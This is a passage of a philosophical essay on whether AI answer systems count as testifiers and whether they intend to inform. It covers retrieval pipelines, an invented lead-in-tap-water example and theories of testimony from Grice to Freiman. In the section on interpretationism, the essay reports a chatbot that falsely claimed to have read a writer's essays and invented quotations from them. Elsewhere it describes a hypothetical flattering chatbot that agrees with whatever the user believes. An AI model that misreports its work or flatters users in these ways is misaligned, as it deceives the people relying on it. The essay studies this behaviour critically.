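# AI answer systems as testifiers: trustworthiness without an intention to inform

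## How AI answers are made and why they raise a problem about testimony

An AI answer system is a product that replies to questions in sentences. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the AI Overviews in Google's search results. The best-known part is the language model, which produces the text, but the system also includes the software that finds web pages, ranks them and displays the reply. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, notes that people increasingly rely on such models for information.

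Most people treat an AI system's answer much as they would a person's reply. Someone asks whether a bridge is open, reads that it is, and sets off. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, but they have mostly had in mind a human speaker who means to tell the hearer something. It is not obvious who or what plays that role in an AI answer system. How the system produces its answers partly determines whether they can still count as testimony and whether the system could be a trustworthy testifier.

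### From question to answer

Developers build the language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the task with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. The training procedure then gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until "right", "around" and "back" come out as likely continuations. According to OpenAI, the model keeps only the adjusted weights, not copies of the sentences, and the same question can get different answers on different days because several continuations are plausible. Pretraining scores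 the model's predictions by how well they match the text, whether or not the text is true.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. Developers train the model on example dialogues and then adjust it toward replies that human raters or automated graders score highly. Language models usually deny being conscious when a user asks, and Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced this denial largely to post-training. Its wording was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small, hand-picked set of dialogues used later, and training on preferences then suppressed the alternatives.

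Once the product is running, each question sets off a chain of steps. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) writes the chain as a series of functions. The system first settles whether to search the web at all. If it searches, it retrieves a set of pages *R* and sorts them into a ranked list π(*R*). The last function produces the answer *Y* together with its citations *C*:

$$(Y, C) = g(q, \pi(R)_{1:k}, u, e, t, \varepsilon)$$

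Here *q* is the question, *u* covers facts about the user such as language and location, *e* is the particular system, *t* is the time, and ε is an element of chance. The expression π(*R*) with the subscript 1:*k* is the top *k* items of the ranked list, and pages ranked lower never reach the model.

The search rarely uses the question as the user typed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard design that rewrites the question for clarity, splits it into sub-questions or adds related terms. Google calls its version "query fan-out". A question about a lawn full of weeds, for example, might become separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) notes that many systems also split documents into passages and retrieve those, so the model can receive a headline without the caveat that appears three paragraphs below it.

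Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured some of this by repeatedly sending 651 questions about US home internet service to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. For each question, ChatGPT wrote about four searches, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. Every page it cited had come from its own search. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked eleventh to twentieth. Order alone explains part of that gap. When the researchers showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if the source came first and in 43% if it came last. Gemini's model had no such bias. Among pages on the same website, those whose titles better matched the users' questions got more citations from Gemini and Perplexity, but not from ChatGPT.

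These were small models answering commercial questions, so the percentages may not apply to, say, a question about public health. The general pattern, in which a system cites mostly from the top of a list it drew up itself, probably does. Not everything in an answer comes from the list, though. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page named it either, and the name came from the model's weights.

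Finally, the display determines how much of this process the reader sees. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated question, with links for readers who want to learn more.

### An invented example

Suppose a water utility publishes a report showing that tap water met the lead standard in 11 of the city's 13 districts. Its press office issues a release headed "Water meets lead standard", with the 11 out of 13 figure in the text below. A resident of one of the two failing districts then asks an answer system whether the tap water at home meets the standard.

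The retriever ranks the press release first because its heading best matches the question. The model shortens the release to a direct reply and a brief qualification about the districts, but the display shows only the reply. The resident reads "Yes, your water meets the lead standard" and fills a glass.

The answer is false about the one thing the resident wanted to know. Yet each part of the system did what its developers had tuned it to do. The retriever found a page that matched the question, the model wrote the kind of short, direct reply that its human raters liked, and the display fit the answer on a small screen. The utility's report was accurate, and nobody wanted a resident to be wrong about lead. The same parts would handle the next report with a reassuring headline in the same way, so the error was not random. This is a structural distortion, a systematic tendency to mislead that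 comes from how a system's parts and incentives fit together.

### Testimony, assertion and warrant

It is natural to say that the system told the resident something false. Whether that is literally correct depends on what telling is.

Philosophers use "testimony" to cover more than statements in court. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it happens whenever one person tells something to someone else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) gives as examples a friend's remark, a newspaper story, a stranger's directions and a doctor's diagnosis. To testify that *p* (any statement, such as "the bridge is open") is at least to tell someone that *p*. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, and in particular whether the speaker must intend to convey the information.

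Assertion is the speech act of presenting *p* as true. Someone who asks whether *p*, jokes that *p* or recites *p* on a stage does not assert it. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses an example from Kant to show what is special about assertion. If I pack a suitcase in front of you with no plan to travel, I give you misleading evidence that I am leaving, but I do not invite you to believe anything. If I say "I am leaving town", I invite you to believe it and take responsibility for its truth. Philosophers widely accept that testifying requires asserting, but whether asserting is enough is more controversial.

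*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes a similar contrast, between two ways of using a source, from the philosophers Miranda Fricker and Edward Craig. A thermometer is a mere source, which we check for calibration, while an informant is a speaker whom we can challenge, correct or accuse of dishonesty. AI answers have the form of an informant's replies. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that models inherit this form from training text, which is full of people telling each other things. On its account, a model acquires "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", and it does not assume responsibility for what it produces in the present exchange. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, treats it as at least conceivable that a testifier could be a reliable robot without free will.

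Warrant is whatever makes a belief well founded enough to be a candidate for knowledge. A lucky guess lacks it even when right. A second resident, who lives in one of the 11 districts that passed, reads the same sentence on the same day and forms a true belief. Whether that belief has warrant is harder to decide, because the system would have displayed the same words to someone whose water had failed. The answer depends largely on where testimony gets its warrant. On the assurance view, it comes at least partly from the speaker's taking responsibility for the truth of what is said. On the reliabilist view, it comes from a process that tends to yield truths.

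### Whether hearers need reasons to believe what they are told

An older dispute concerns the hearer's side of the exchange. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that we need independent reasons to believe what we are told. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Nick Leonard's 2021 survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that on this view a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons don't rest on more testimony, and she has no unanswered reason for doubt. The view is called reductionism because it reduces learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. I hear the speaker, remember that people like this have usually been right, and infer that this one is right too. Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists ask for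 evidence about this speaker on this occasion.

Anti-reductionists, following Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a default right to believe what people say unless there is an unanswered reason to doubt it. Reid argued that if trust in others came from experience, it would start weak and grow with age, but it is in fact strongest in early childhood, and experience then limits it.

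Both sides face awkward cases. Global reductionists need evidence that is hard to get, because to confirm what Alice says I may need Bill's word, and to confirm Bill's I may need Carly's. Local reductionists have trouble with the traveller who has just arrived in a foreign country and asks a stranger for directions to the hotel. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger but seems justified in following the directions. Critics of the default right say it permits gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines finding a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason either to doubt the report or to believe it. Hybrid views place requirements on both hearer and speaker, for instance that the hearer have modest reasons for belief and that the speaker actually be reliable.

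An answer system falls somewhere between the stranger and the notebook. The resident in the water example may have had many good answers from it. A local reductionist will want to know how many of them concerned local water, and how many the resident checked. The anti-reductionist has a different difficulty, because the default right is a right to believe what someone tells us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry supports a default of this kind with background facts: upbringing teaches people to be honest, liars risk their reputations, and speakers feel some duty to answer a question or admit that they cannot. These are mostly facts about people. A company's reputation may give some similar support for believing its product, but that would need to be shown.

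Whether an answer system testifies therefore matters more to anti-reductionists, for whom it may determine whether the resident had any right to take that "Yes" at face value. Reductionists would ask for a track record from any source, whether a witness or a thermometer.

### The argument that an answer system cannot be a trustworthy testifier

The case against answer systems, set out below, depends on the idea of an intention to inform, which is the aim of getting a hearer to learn that *p* by saying that *p*.

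1. Testifying that *p* requires an intention to inform someone that *p*.
2. No component of the answer system has that intention.
3. The system as a whole has no intention that its components lack.
4. So the system does not testify.
5. Only what testifies can be a trustworthy testifier.
6. So the system is not a trustworthy testifier.

The components are the model, the retrieval, the ranking and the display. The company that runs them is not a component, so the argument leaves open whether the company tells users anything. It also leaves open whether the system is useful, since people sensibly rely on good thermometers even though thermometers don't testify.

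Line 4 follows from premises 1, 2 and 3, and line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2, 3 or 5, and each choice has different consequences.

If premise 1 were false, the reply about the water could be false testimony even though nothing and nobody in the system meant to inform the resident. If premise 2 were false, some part of the system, most plausibly the language model, would have the intention that testifying requires, and that part would be the first candidate for testifier. If premise 3 were false, the system as a whole could intend to inform people even though none of its parts did, much as some philosophers think a committee can hold a view that no member holds. If premise 5 were false, a system that tells nobody anything could still deserve the kind of trust people give an honest and competent witness.

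## Whether any part of the system intends to inform

Premise 2 is that no component of an answer system intends to inform, and Premise 3 is that the whole system has no intention that its components lack. Both depend on what it takes to intend to inform, and the best-known account, from the philosopher Paul Grice, sets demanding conditions.

### Grice's three intentions

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began with spots that mean measles. Nobody intends anything by the spots, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, then the spots didn't mean measles after all. Speakers are different, because a speaker can mean something false. The University of Washington's *Grice on Meaning* sets out what this takes. A speaker who means that *p* must intend:

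1. that the audience believe that *p*;
2. that the audience recognise intention 1;
3. that the audience come to believe that *p* by means of that recognition.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of someone who shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre. Normally the person intends the audience to believe there is a fire, to recognize that intention, and to believe partly because they recognize it. Someone who blurts out the word because of a nervous tic has none of these intentions, even if the audience still runs for the doors.

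The intention to inform in premise 2 is closest to intention 1. *p* has to reach the hearer through what the speaker says, but the hearer need not think about the speaker's aims. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) describes Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's similar distinction between an "informative" intention to convey some content and a "communicative" intention to make the informative intention obvious to both speaker and hearer.

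The difference matters because Grice's full set of intentions is demanding. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates well without any intention about how a caregiver will recognise intentions. If premise 2 meant only that language models lack intentions 2 and 3, it might well be true, but it would be true of toddlers too. The harder question is whether anything in the system aims for the hearer to learn that *p*.

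### The parts of the water example

The resident in the water example read "Yes, your water meets the lead standard" in a district that had failed it.

The retriever only matches text to text, so it would return the same press release to a journalist collecting misleading headlines. Nothing in the retriever or the ranking represents what the resident believes or might come to believe, so both lack even intention 1. The display cut the qualification about the districts because of a length limit that applies regardless of what the text says.

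The remaining component is the language model. It used the press release to write an answer to the question, and its draft included the qualification. So if any component was trying to tell the resident something, it was the model, but the resident did not read what the model was trying to convey.

Current models also do much more than continue a text. In an agent, the model writes out its reasoning, chooses searches, reads the results and may search again before it replies. Given the resident's question, a good agent might ask for the address or look for the utility's figures by district. Any argument that AI answer systems lack intentions has to apply to agents like this too.

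### The case against

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) say that a speaker implicitly intends to convey that *p* when her thought that *p* explains what she says. She doesn't have to think about her own intentions. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and says so because she believes it.

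They argue that nothing like this happens in a language model:

- The software that prepares text for the model splits it into frequent fragments, which often aren't units of meaning, and gives each fragment a single code. "Bat" gets the same code for the animal and for the sports equipment.
- The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it registers that its input is language.
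- Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.
- The model picks its words partly at random and can give contradictory answers to the same question. Sita may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief.

The point about "bat" is weak, because the shared code is only where processing starts. Stone and Stojnić (2026) also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the network goes on to compute a representation of each word that varies with its context. When "racket" appears near tennis words, training pushes its representation away from that of "racket" in the sense of noise. The point about randomness is better, though it has less force against a system whose answers vary in wording but agree in content.

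Stone and Stojnić's own argument starts from post-training, so it fits current products more closely. Developers tune a chatbot to score well on a reward model, a program that predicts how much human raters would like a reply. The reward model scores text, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour text that conveys *p*. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P". A flattering chatbot might reliably favour the word "yes" rather than either claim, answering "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right.

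They add two further objections. First, philosophers such as Michael Bratman hold that an intention, unlike a preference, involves commitment. Someone who has decided to take the train, for example, stops comparing flights. A system that picks the highest-scoring output need not be committed to anything. Second, the scores reflect what raters liked on average and don't track what this particular user believes.

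Stone and Stojnić think that retrieval, agent loops and step-by-step reasoning change little here, since the same reward model guides the choice of output. I find this the least convincing part of their case.

An agent behaves much like Bratman's committed planner when it writes "find the result for this district", spends several searches on that goal and doesn't pursue other leads. Raters' approval shaped this habit, but that doesn't settle what guides the agent now. Other people's approval also shapes how children learn to talk, and adults still sometimes speak in order to inform.

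### Meaning without intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that because a model has no intentions, its sentences mean nothing. They say readers give the text "ersatz" meaning by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it. This can still be a good way to learn things. But on their view, the reply about the water was not even false, and such outputs don't qualify as testimony.

Stone and Stojnić reject that inference. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse the text "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed the message, although the doctor didn't intend this. Similarly, a player who wants to say "tennis racket" but slips and says "tennis bat" has still produced the word "bat", with its usual meaning.

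These speakers did intend something, so the cases show only that meaning can differ from intention. Stone and Stojnić need their positive account to cover a producer that intends nothing. On that account, a sentence has meaning if it uses conventional forms with the right history and fits into a conversation in the right way. The account has the practical advantage of making sense of ordinary complaints about AI. Someone who says that a chatbot invented a quotation is saying that its sentence was false, and a meaningless string can't be false. On this view, the resident would have read a false sentence about the water even if premise 2 were true.

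### The case for

Some philosophers think that intentions require less than this. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) describes a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence crediting him with Gödel's incompleteness proof. When Luke repeats it, he still says something about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happen to trace the same sentence in sand say nothing. If referring requires an intention at all, it requires only a "lightweight" one, an implicit aim to use the word as one's community does. Children have this aim without being able to describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it.

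Even if they do intend to refer, that doesn't refute premise 2. An actor playing Hamlet uses "Denmark" to refer to Denmark without informing anyone about it. An intention to refer removes one obstacle to an intention to inform, but it doesn't establish that intention.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suspect that the theories are too closely tied to humans. Philosophers developed them from human cases, and some of the conditions may describe how people happen to meet a requirement that other systems could meet differently. They propose abstracting away the human details and applying what remains. For intention, that might mean looking for any state that selects words for their content and keeps doing so as circumstances change. In later work they go further and call ChatGPT a full linguistic agent that believes and asserts things. Stone and Stojnić object that this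 leaves open the main question of what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would consist in.

Interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* and other works trace to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain its behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts how it would answer further questions. Such an explanation has to be simpler than its rivals and predict well across many situations, so interpretationism does not imply that a falling apple wants to reach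 the ground.

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays, in an exchange that Stone and Stojnić discuss. The chatbot praised essays it had not opened, insisted that it had read every word and invented quotations from them. An aim to please explains this behavior much better than an aim to inform. An aim to inform would better explain an agent that looks up the district's figures and corrects the resident's mistaken assumption. An interpretationist should therefore expect premise 2 to be false of some systems, on some tasks, and true of others. Interpretationism is itself disputed, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that it deserves some confidence.

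### Evidence from inside the models and from their answers

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act on them. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. But representing that the water is safe is different from aiming to make someone believe it.

Some evidence suggests that models represent what the user wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the internal states of six models. The probe could tell whether someone sharing a piece of work wanted recognition or an evaluation. Three of the models still tended to respond to the message's surface content, critiquing the code when the sender wanted recognition. For the resident's question, this suggests that a model may represent that the person cares about one particular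 tap and still write a reply about the city.

There is less evidence about planning. Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025), in *SWI*, had models write out an intent before answering, as a plan for their reasoning. A written plan can guide the text after it, but it doesn't show that the model had the same aim before writing it down. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for matching internal states to beliefs or intentions are too fragile to settle such questions, and would start from behaviour.

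*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a behavioural test based on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, but the sentence is absurd because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. A model that understands assertion should therefore connect the words with the speaker's state of mind.

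The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They built sentences from 200 statements and asked the models whether it made sense for a character called Robin to say them. Overall, the models accepted "*p*, but I don't believe that" less often than "*p*, but that's okay" and more often than "*p*, but it isn't", which is the same order people give. Rewording the sentence made little difference. When Robin was only reading *p* aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, so the models were responding to more than the words themselves.

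A second experiment asked each model to play two roles. As speaker, it rated what Robin would say in each of 12 situations, which differed in her evidence and beliefs. As listener, it rated which situations she might be in, given what she said. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow this rule:

$$L_1(s \mid M) \propto P(s)\,S_1(M \mid s)$$

Here *M* is the paradoxical sentence, *s* is a situation, and *P*(*s*) is how likely *s* was beforehand. *S*₁ is the probability that Robin would say *M* in *s*, and *L*₁ is the probability the listener gives *s* after hearing *M*. If Robin would never say *M* in some situation, the listener should rule it out.

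Most models didn't. With reasoning on, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out when they were the speaker, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in 70% of the reasoning chains by citing a rule, such as the paradox itself. None derived what Robin could say from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

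The study provides less evidence about the models' own intentions. The models were judging Robin, and nobody tested whether they believe what they tell users. Most of the models were fairly small, and the researchers compared the two roles with an ideal listener, not with people. Still, the results are a reason not to infer an intention to inform from a model's fluent talk about honesty and belief.

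### From the parts to the whole

Even if premise 2 is true, a conclusion about the whole system still requires premise 3. Premise 3 can't rest on a general rule that wholes have only the intentions of their parts, because the utility's press officer can intend to tell people about lead even though no single neuron in the officer's brain does.

Cappelen and Dever raise the same issue with an imaginary credit-scoring network that gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie points to one artificial neuron, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that number indicates about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole gives the bank information. Lucie wonders how meaningless steps can add up to a meaningful result. Her question is fair, but it can't be a decisive objection, because it applies equally to the human brain.

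Premise 3 therefore needs an argument about how the components work together. A person who wants a neighbour to know about the lead chooses words with that in mind, notices a puzzled look and explains again. In the water example, information flows only one way. The display removes the qualification, and the model gets no signal that this has happened. No component would do anything differently if the resident filled a glass. If the whole system wanted to inform the resident, we would expect a correction, but none comes. Even an interpretationist therefore has little reason to attribute that wish to the system, so premise 3 looks right in this case.

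The case against an intention to inform looks weaker for an agent that can inspect the finished page, notice that a qualification is missing and restore it. The agent's aim might belong to the model, notes, tools and display together, even if none of them had it alone.

### Functions and general aims

A system can have the function of informing people without intending to inform them. A station departure board exists to tell passengers when trains leave, and it can fail at this by showing the wrong time, but it has no intentions. An answer system may have the same kind of function, though this leaves open whether that function is enough for its answers to count as assertions.

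The system's designers do have intentions, but usually general ones. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a very precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought about. Its maker intended whatever number appears to count as the temperature, and that general intention covers this reading too. Similarly, no bank employee needs to have a particular customer's balance in mind for a form letter to report it, because the software copies each balance from the account into the letter.

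Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots break this connection because their designers don't determine what a given reply says or how it says it. The engineers in the water example wanted the system's answers to be true, but none of them had this resident's tap in mind. If they had seen the utility's report, they would have wanted the answer to be no. Their general aim of true answers gives them no intention to convey that the water met the standard, and it counts against the sentence the resident read.

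## Whether testimony requires an intention to inform

The argument that the water system gave no testimony relies on premise 1 as well as the claim that nothing in the system meant to inform the resident. Premise 1 is that testifying that *p* requires an intention to inform someone that *p*. Most philosophers who have defined testimony would accept something close to this. The main exception is Jennifer Lackey, who nevertheless thinks that machines can't testify.

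### Four definitions

C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book on testimony set off much of the current debate, started from the idea of a witness giving evidence. Graham, in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, sets out the resulting definition. A speaker who states that *p* testifies that *p* if and only if:

1. the statement is evidence that *p*, and the speaker offers it as evidence;
2. the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state truly that *p*;
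3. the statement bears on a disputed or unresolved question, and the speaker directs it at people who need evidence about it.

Graham objected in 1997 that Coady's definition rules out bad witnesses. An incompetent witness still testifies, and so does a liar. People can also testify about a question that is already settled. Graham's replacement turns most of Coady's conditions into conditions on what the speaker intends and believes. The speaker must offer the statement as evidence, intend the audience to believe that the speaker is competent to make it, and think that it bears on an open question. The speaker no longer has to be competent, and the question no longer has to be open, but the definition requires more intentions of the speaker than Coady's does.

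Elizabeth Fricker equates testifying with telling, and holds that people who tell others something are responsible for its truth.

Lackey thinks these disputes arise because the concept of testimony has two aspects, a diagnosis she gives in *The nature of testimony* (2006). For the speaker, testimony is something one does on purpose. For the hearer, it is a source of belief. Her definition therefore offers two ways to qualify. Someone testifies that *p* by making an act of communication if, partly because of the act's content, either

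- the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information that *p*, or
- hearers reasonably take the act as conveying that information.

Either is enough, so if Lackey is right, premise 1 is false.

### A diary, a station announcement and the water reply

Sylvia Plath's diaries came out after her death. Suppose an entry mentions that it rained on a certain afternoon, and a reader comes to believe that it did. Plath was not offering the entry to anyone as evidence, so it doesn't meet Coady's definition or Graham's. It also doesn't meet Fricker's, since she was not telling anyone anything. Coady dealt with such cases by adding a wider category of "documentary testimony". Lackey's definition already covers the entry, because the reader reasonably takes it as conveying that it rained. This seems an advantage, since if Plath had put the same sentence in a letter, its recipient would have learned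 about the rain in much the same way as the reader of the diary.

Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making a statement when no one is. She doesn't think passengers should stop believing them. A passenger who finds out the voice is automatic has as much reason as before to go to the platform it announces.

The announcement is arguably real testimony by the railway. Its staff chose the words and when to play them, have the authority to say where trains will stop, and direct the message at people who need to know. On Coady's definition, the railway testifies, although the loudspeaker does not. Lackey's second alternative seems to cover the announcement too.

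The water reply differs from the announcement because nobody at the company chose the sentence "Yes, your water meets the lead standard" or offered it as evidence. The reply therefore does not count as testimony under the definitions of Coady, Graham and Fricker, unless the company counts as speaking through whatever its product displays.

The answer seems to pass Lackey's test, since the resident asked a question and could reasonably interpret the reply as conveying that the water was fine. Whether it was reasonable to *believe* the reply is a separate question, because we can reasonably take a known liar to be conveying that *p* without believing that *p*.

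### Why Lackey excludes machines

Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey does not accept this result. She restricts testimony to persons because they have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives". She counts some non-human animals as persons, so her distinction is between creatures with minds and everything else.

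Her second alternative doesn't mention motives. If her definition supports the restriction at all, it does so through the phrase "act of communication". An example from Graham illustrates why some limit of this kind is necessary. Dennis, stranded on an island, lights driftwood arranged to read "S.O.S.", and a passing pilot concludes that someone needs help. In a second version, lightning sets fire to driftwood that happens to form the same letters. The pilot draws the same conclusion just as reasonably, even though lightning doesn't testify.

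One possible difference between Plath and the lightning is that Plath meant to put a thought into words, even if she meant no one to read them. If an act of communication requires an intention to express a thought, Lackey can count the diary as testimony and exclude any device that means nothing by its output. But an intention to express *p* is weaker than an intention to inform someone that *p*. Defending the original argument this way would therefore require rewriting premise 1 and then showing that no component of the system means to express anything. That is harder to show than premise 2, especially for an agent that plans its searches around a question.

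Even so, the weaker requirement might exclude the water reply, since the displayed sentence was not the answer that the model drafted.

Another answer is that Plath's sentence came from a practice of recording things in language, while the shape of the driftwood was an accident. An answer system's output would then be like Plath's sentence, since the system's makers built it to answer questions in sentences. Either answer fits Lackey's definition. Her restriction to persons fits it too, but needs a separate argument.

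### Testimony as an act and as a source of belief

In *Testimony is not disjunctive*, Graham (2022) replies to Lackey that "testimony" is an ordinary ambiguous word, not a single concept with two halves. In everyday English it names two kinds of speech act, which Graham's earlier paper distinguishes as informing people of something and confirming it on good grounds. Philosophers use it both for assertion and for the whole process of forming beliefs by understanding what others assert.

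Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about speech acts, since to inform someone that *p*, in Graham's sense, a speaker must at least purport to want the hearer to believe it. It is much less plausible as a claim about how hearers form beliefs. Suppose Colleen is practising her English and says "John is hilarious" to nobody in particular. Agnieszka overhears, thinks Colleen is telling her something, and believes it. Nobody has testified to Agnieszka, but she has gone through the same steps as a hearer who has been told. Graham calls the result a comprehension-based belief, because it rests on the hearer's capacity to understand assertions, whether or not anyone made one.

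Graham argues by analogy with perception that comprehension-based beliefs can be justified in the same way as beliefs based on real testimony. Some philosophers hold that perceptual experiences justify beliefs because of what they are like from the inside, and an illusion can be like a true perception in that respect. Others hold that experiences justify beliefs because perception is reliable in normal conditions, even if it goes wrong on a particular occasion. On either view, illusions can justify beliefs too. If the same is true of understanding speech, the resident could be justified in believing the reply about the water even though nobody told them anything. Graham leaves open whether such beliefs can also be knowledge.

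The reliabilist half of the analogy depends on normal conditions, in which most of what people take for assertions are assertions, and most of those are true. People could safely assume this when nearly every sentence had an author. Those who get much of their information from AI answers need a separate reason to think that the answers are usually true.

Premise 1 is therefore defensible as a claim about what speakers do. It supports the conclusion that the water system did not testify, but not the conclusion that the resident had no right to believe the reply.

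### Freiman's assumptions and "AI-testimony"

Giving up premise 1 would not be enough to make an answer system a testifier, since philosophers have excluded machines on other grounds too. Freiman identifies three assumptions behind the exclusion:

- A testifier must intend to give the testimony.
- A testifier must be open to normative assessment, meaning that others can judge it rational or irrational, responsible or careless.
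- A testifier must be something that people can trust, and not merely rely on.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg illustrates the second assumption by noting that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, but not the computer. Plath's diary is consistent with this assumption, since a reader can still call her a careless observer.

Freiman accepts that machines fail on all three counts, and thinks that questions about intention, responsibility and trust should go to the people and institutions behind them. He leaves "testimony" to humans and proposes a parallel concept, AI-testimony, with three conditions:

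1. The output states a proposition, or lets the user infer one.
2. An AI generates the content and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. Receiving it is like receiving testimony from a human, which is a matter of degree.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a stored instruction to attach the pads, and a phone that reads out a brother's text message, since that is the brother's testimony. A virtual assistant meets the condition when it looks up how many vaccine doses the world has administered and builds a sentence around the number. Station announcements could meet it or fail it, depending on whether software assembles them from live data or plays complete recordings, although passengers may hear no difference.

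The water reply meets all three conditions. Freiman's final definition, of *gaining knowledge* by AI-testimony, adds only that *p* must be true. This is too weak, since it implies that the second resident, whose district passed, gained knowledge just because the reply happened to be true there. A good account would have to address how the system arrived at its answer.

Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), finds a different problem. A student has several language models write an essay about the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one version and hands it in. The professor recognises it as machine-written but still learns something about Soviet media. The second condition may exclude this apparently good example of AI-testimony because a human selected the text. Much of the AI-written text that people read in journalism or politics has gone through a similar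 human selection.

### Other classifications

The obvious alternative is to class beliefs from answer systems with beliefs from clocks and thermometers, as *instrument-based beliefs*. On Ernest Sosa's account, such a belief is justified if the instrument is reliable in the circumstances and the user has good reason to assume so, such as past experience or other people's word. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) discusses the objection that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so a clock showing 1:55:06 would never justify a belief about the time. The reply is that people interpret the reading and believe only that it is *about* 1:55. A more serious difficulty is that theories of instruments mostly cover readings and signals, and offer little on a source that produces sentences on any subject, some with qualifications that matter.

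In earlier work, Freiman proposed *technology-based belief* as a third category. These beliefs come from a non-human source, as with an instrument, but their content is in natural language, as with testimony. Iizuka objects that the proposal is only a rough sketch and does not explain when such beliefs are justified.

Freiman and Boaz Miller had also suggested the category of *quasi-testimony* for machine output that resembles testimony but isn't testimony. They based the contrast partly on machines' trouble with puns, cynicism and humour, which is a much weaker contrast now. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, argues that this category is unnecessary because AI testimony is acceptable as testimony.

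Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by what the user does with the output. A user who takes the sentence at face value regards the system as a testifier, while one who interprets it regards the system as an instrument. For example, a resident who read "Yes, your water meets the lead standard" and concluded only that this probably appeared on some official page would be using the system as an instrument. The same person might regard the system differently at different times.

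Users can also filter what they read. Iizuka gives a simple model in which *a* is the probability that the system's statement is true and *b* is the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. If *T* means that the statement is true and *B* that the user believes it, then

$$P(T \mid B) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

With a mediocre system (*a* = 0.6) and a discerning user (*b* = 0.9), about 93% of the statements the user believes are true. But if the user can do no better than a coin toss (*b* = 0.5), that share equals *a*, so filtering doesn't help. The resident was close to this case because the displayed sentence gave no clue that anything was missing. Iizuka acknowledges that nobody yet knows how good people are at spotting an AI's errors, and that a tendency to see programs as people could make them worse at it.

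### Bell's proposal to model AI systems as testifiers

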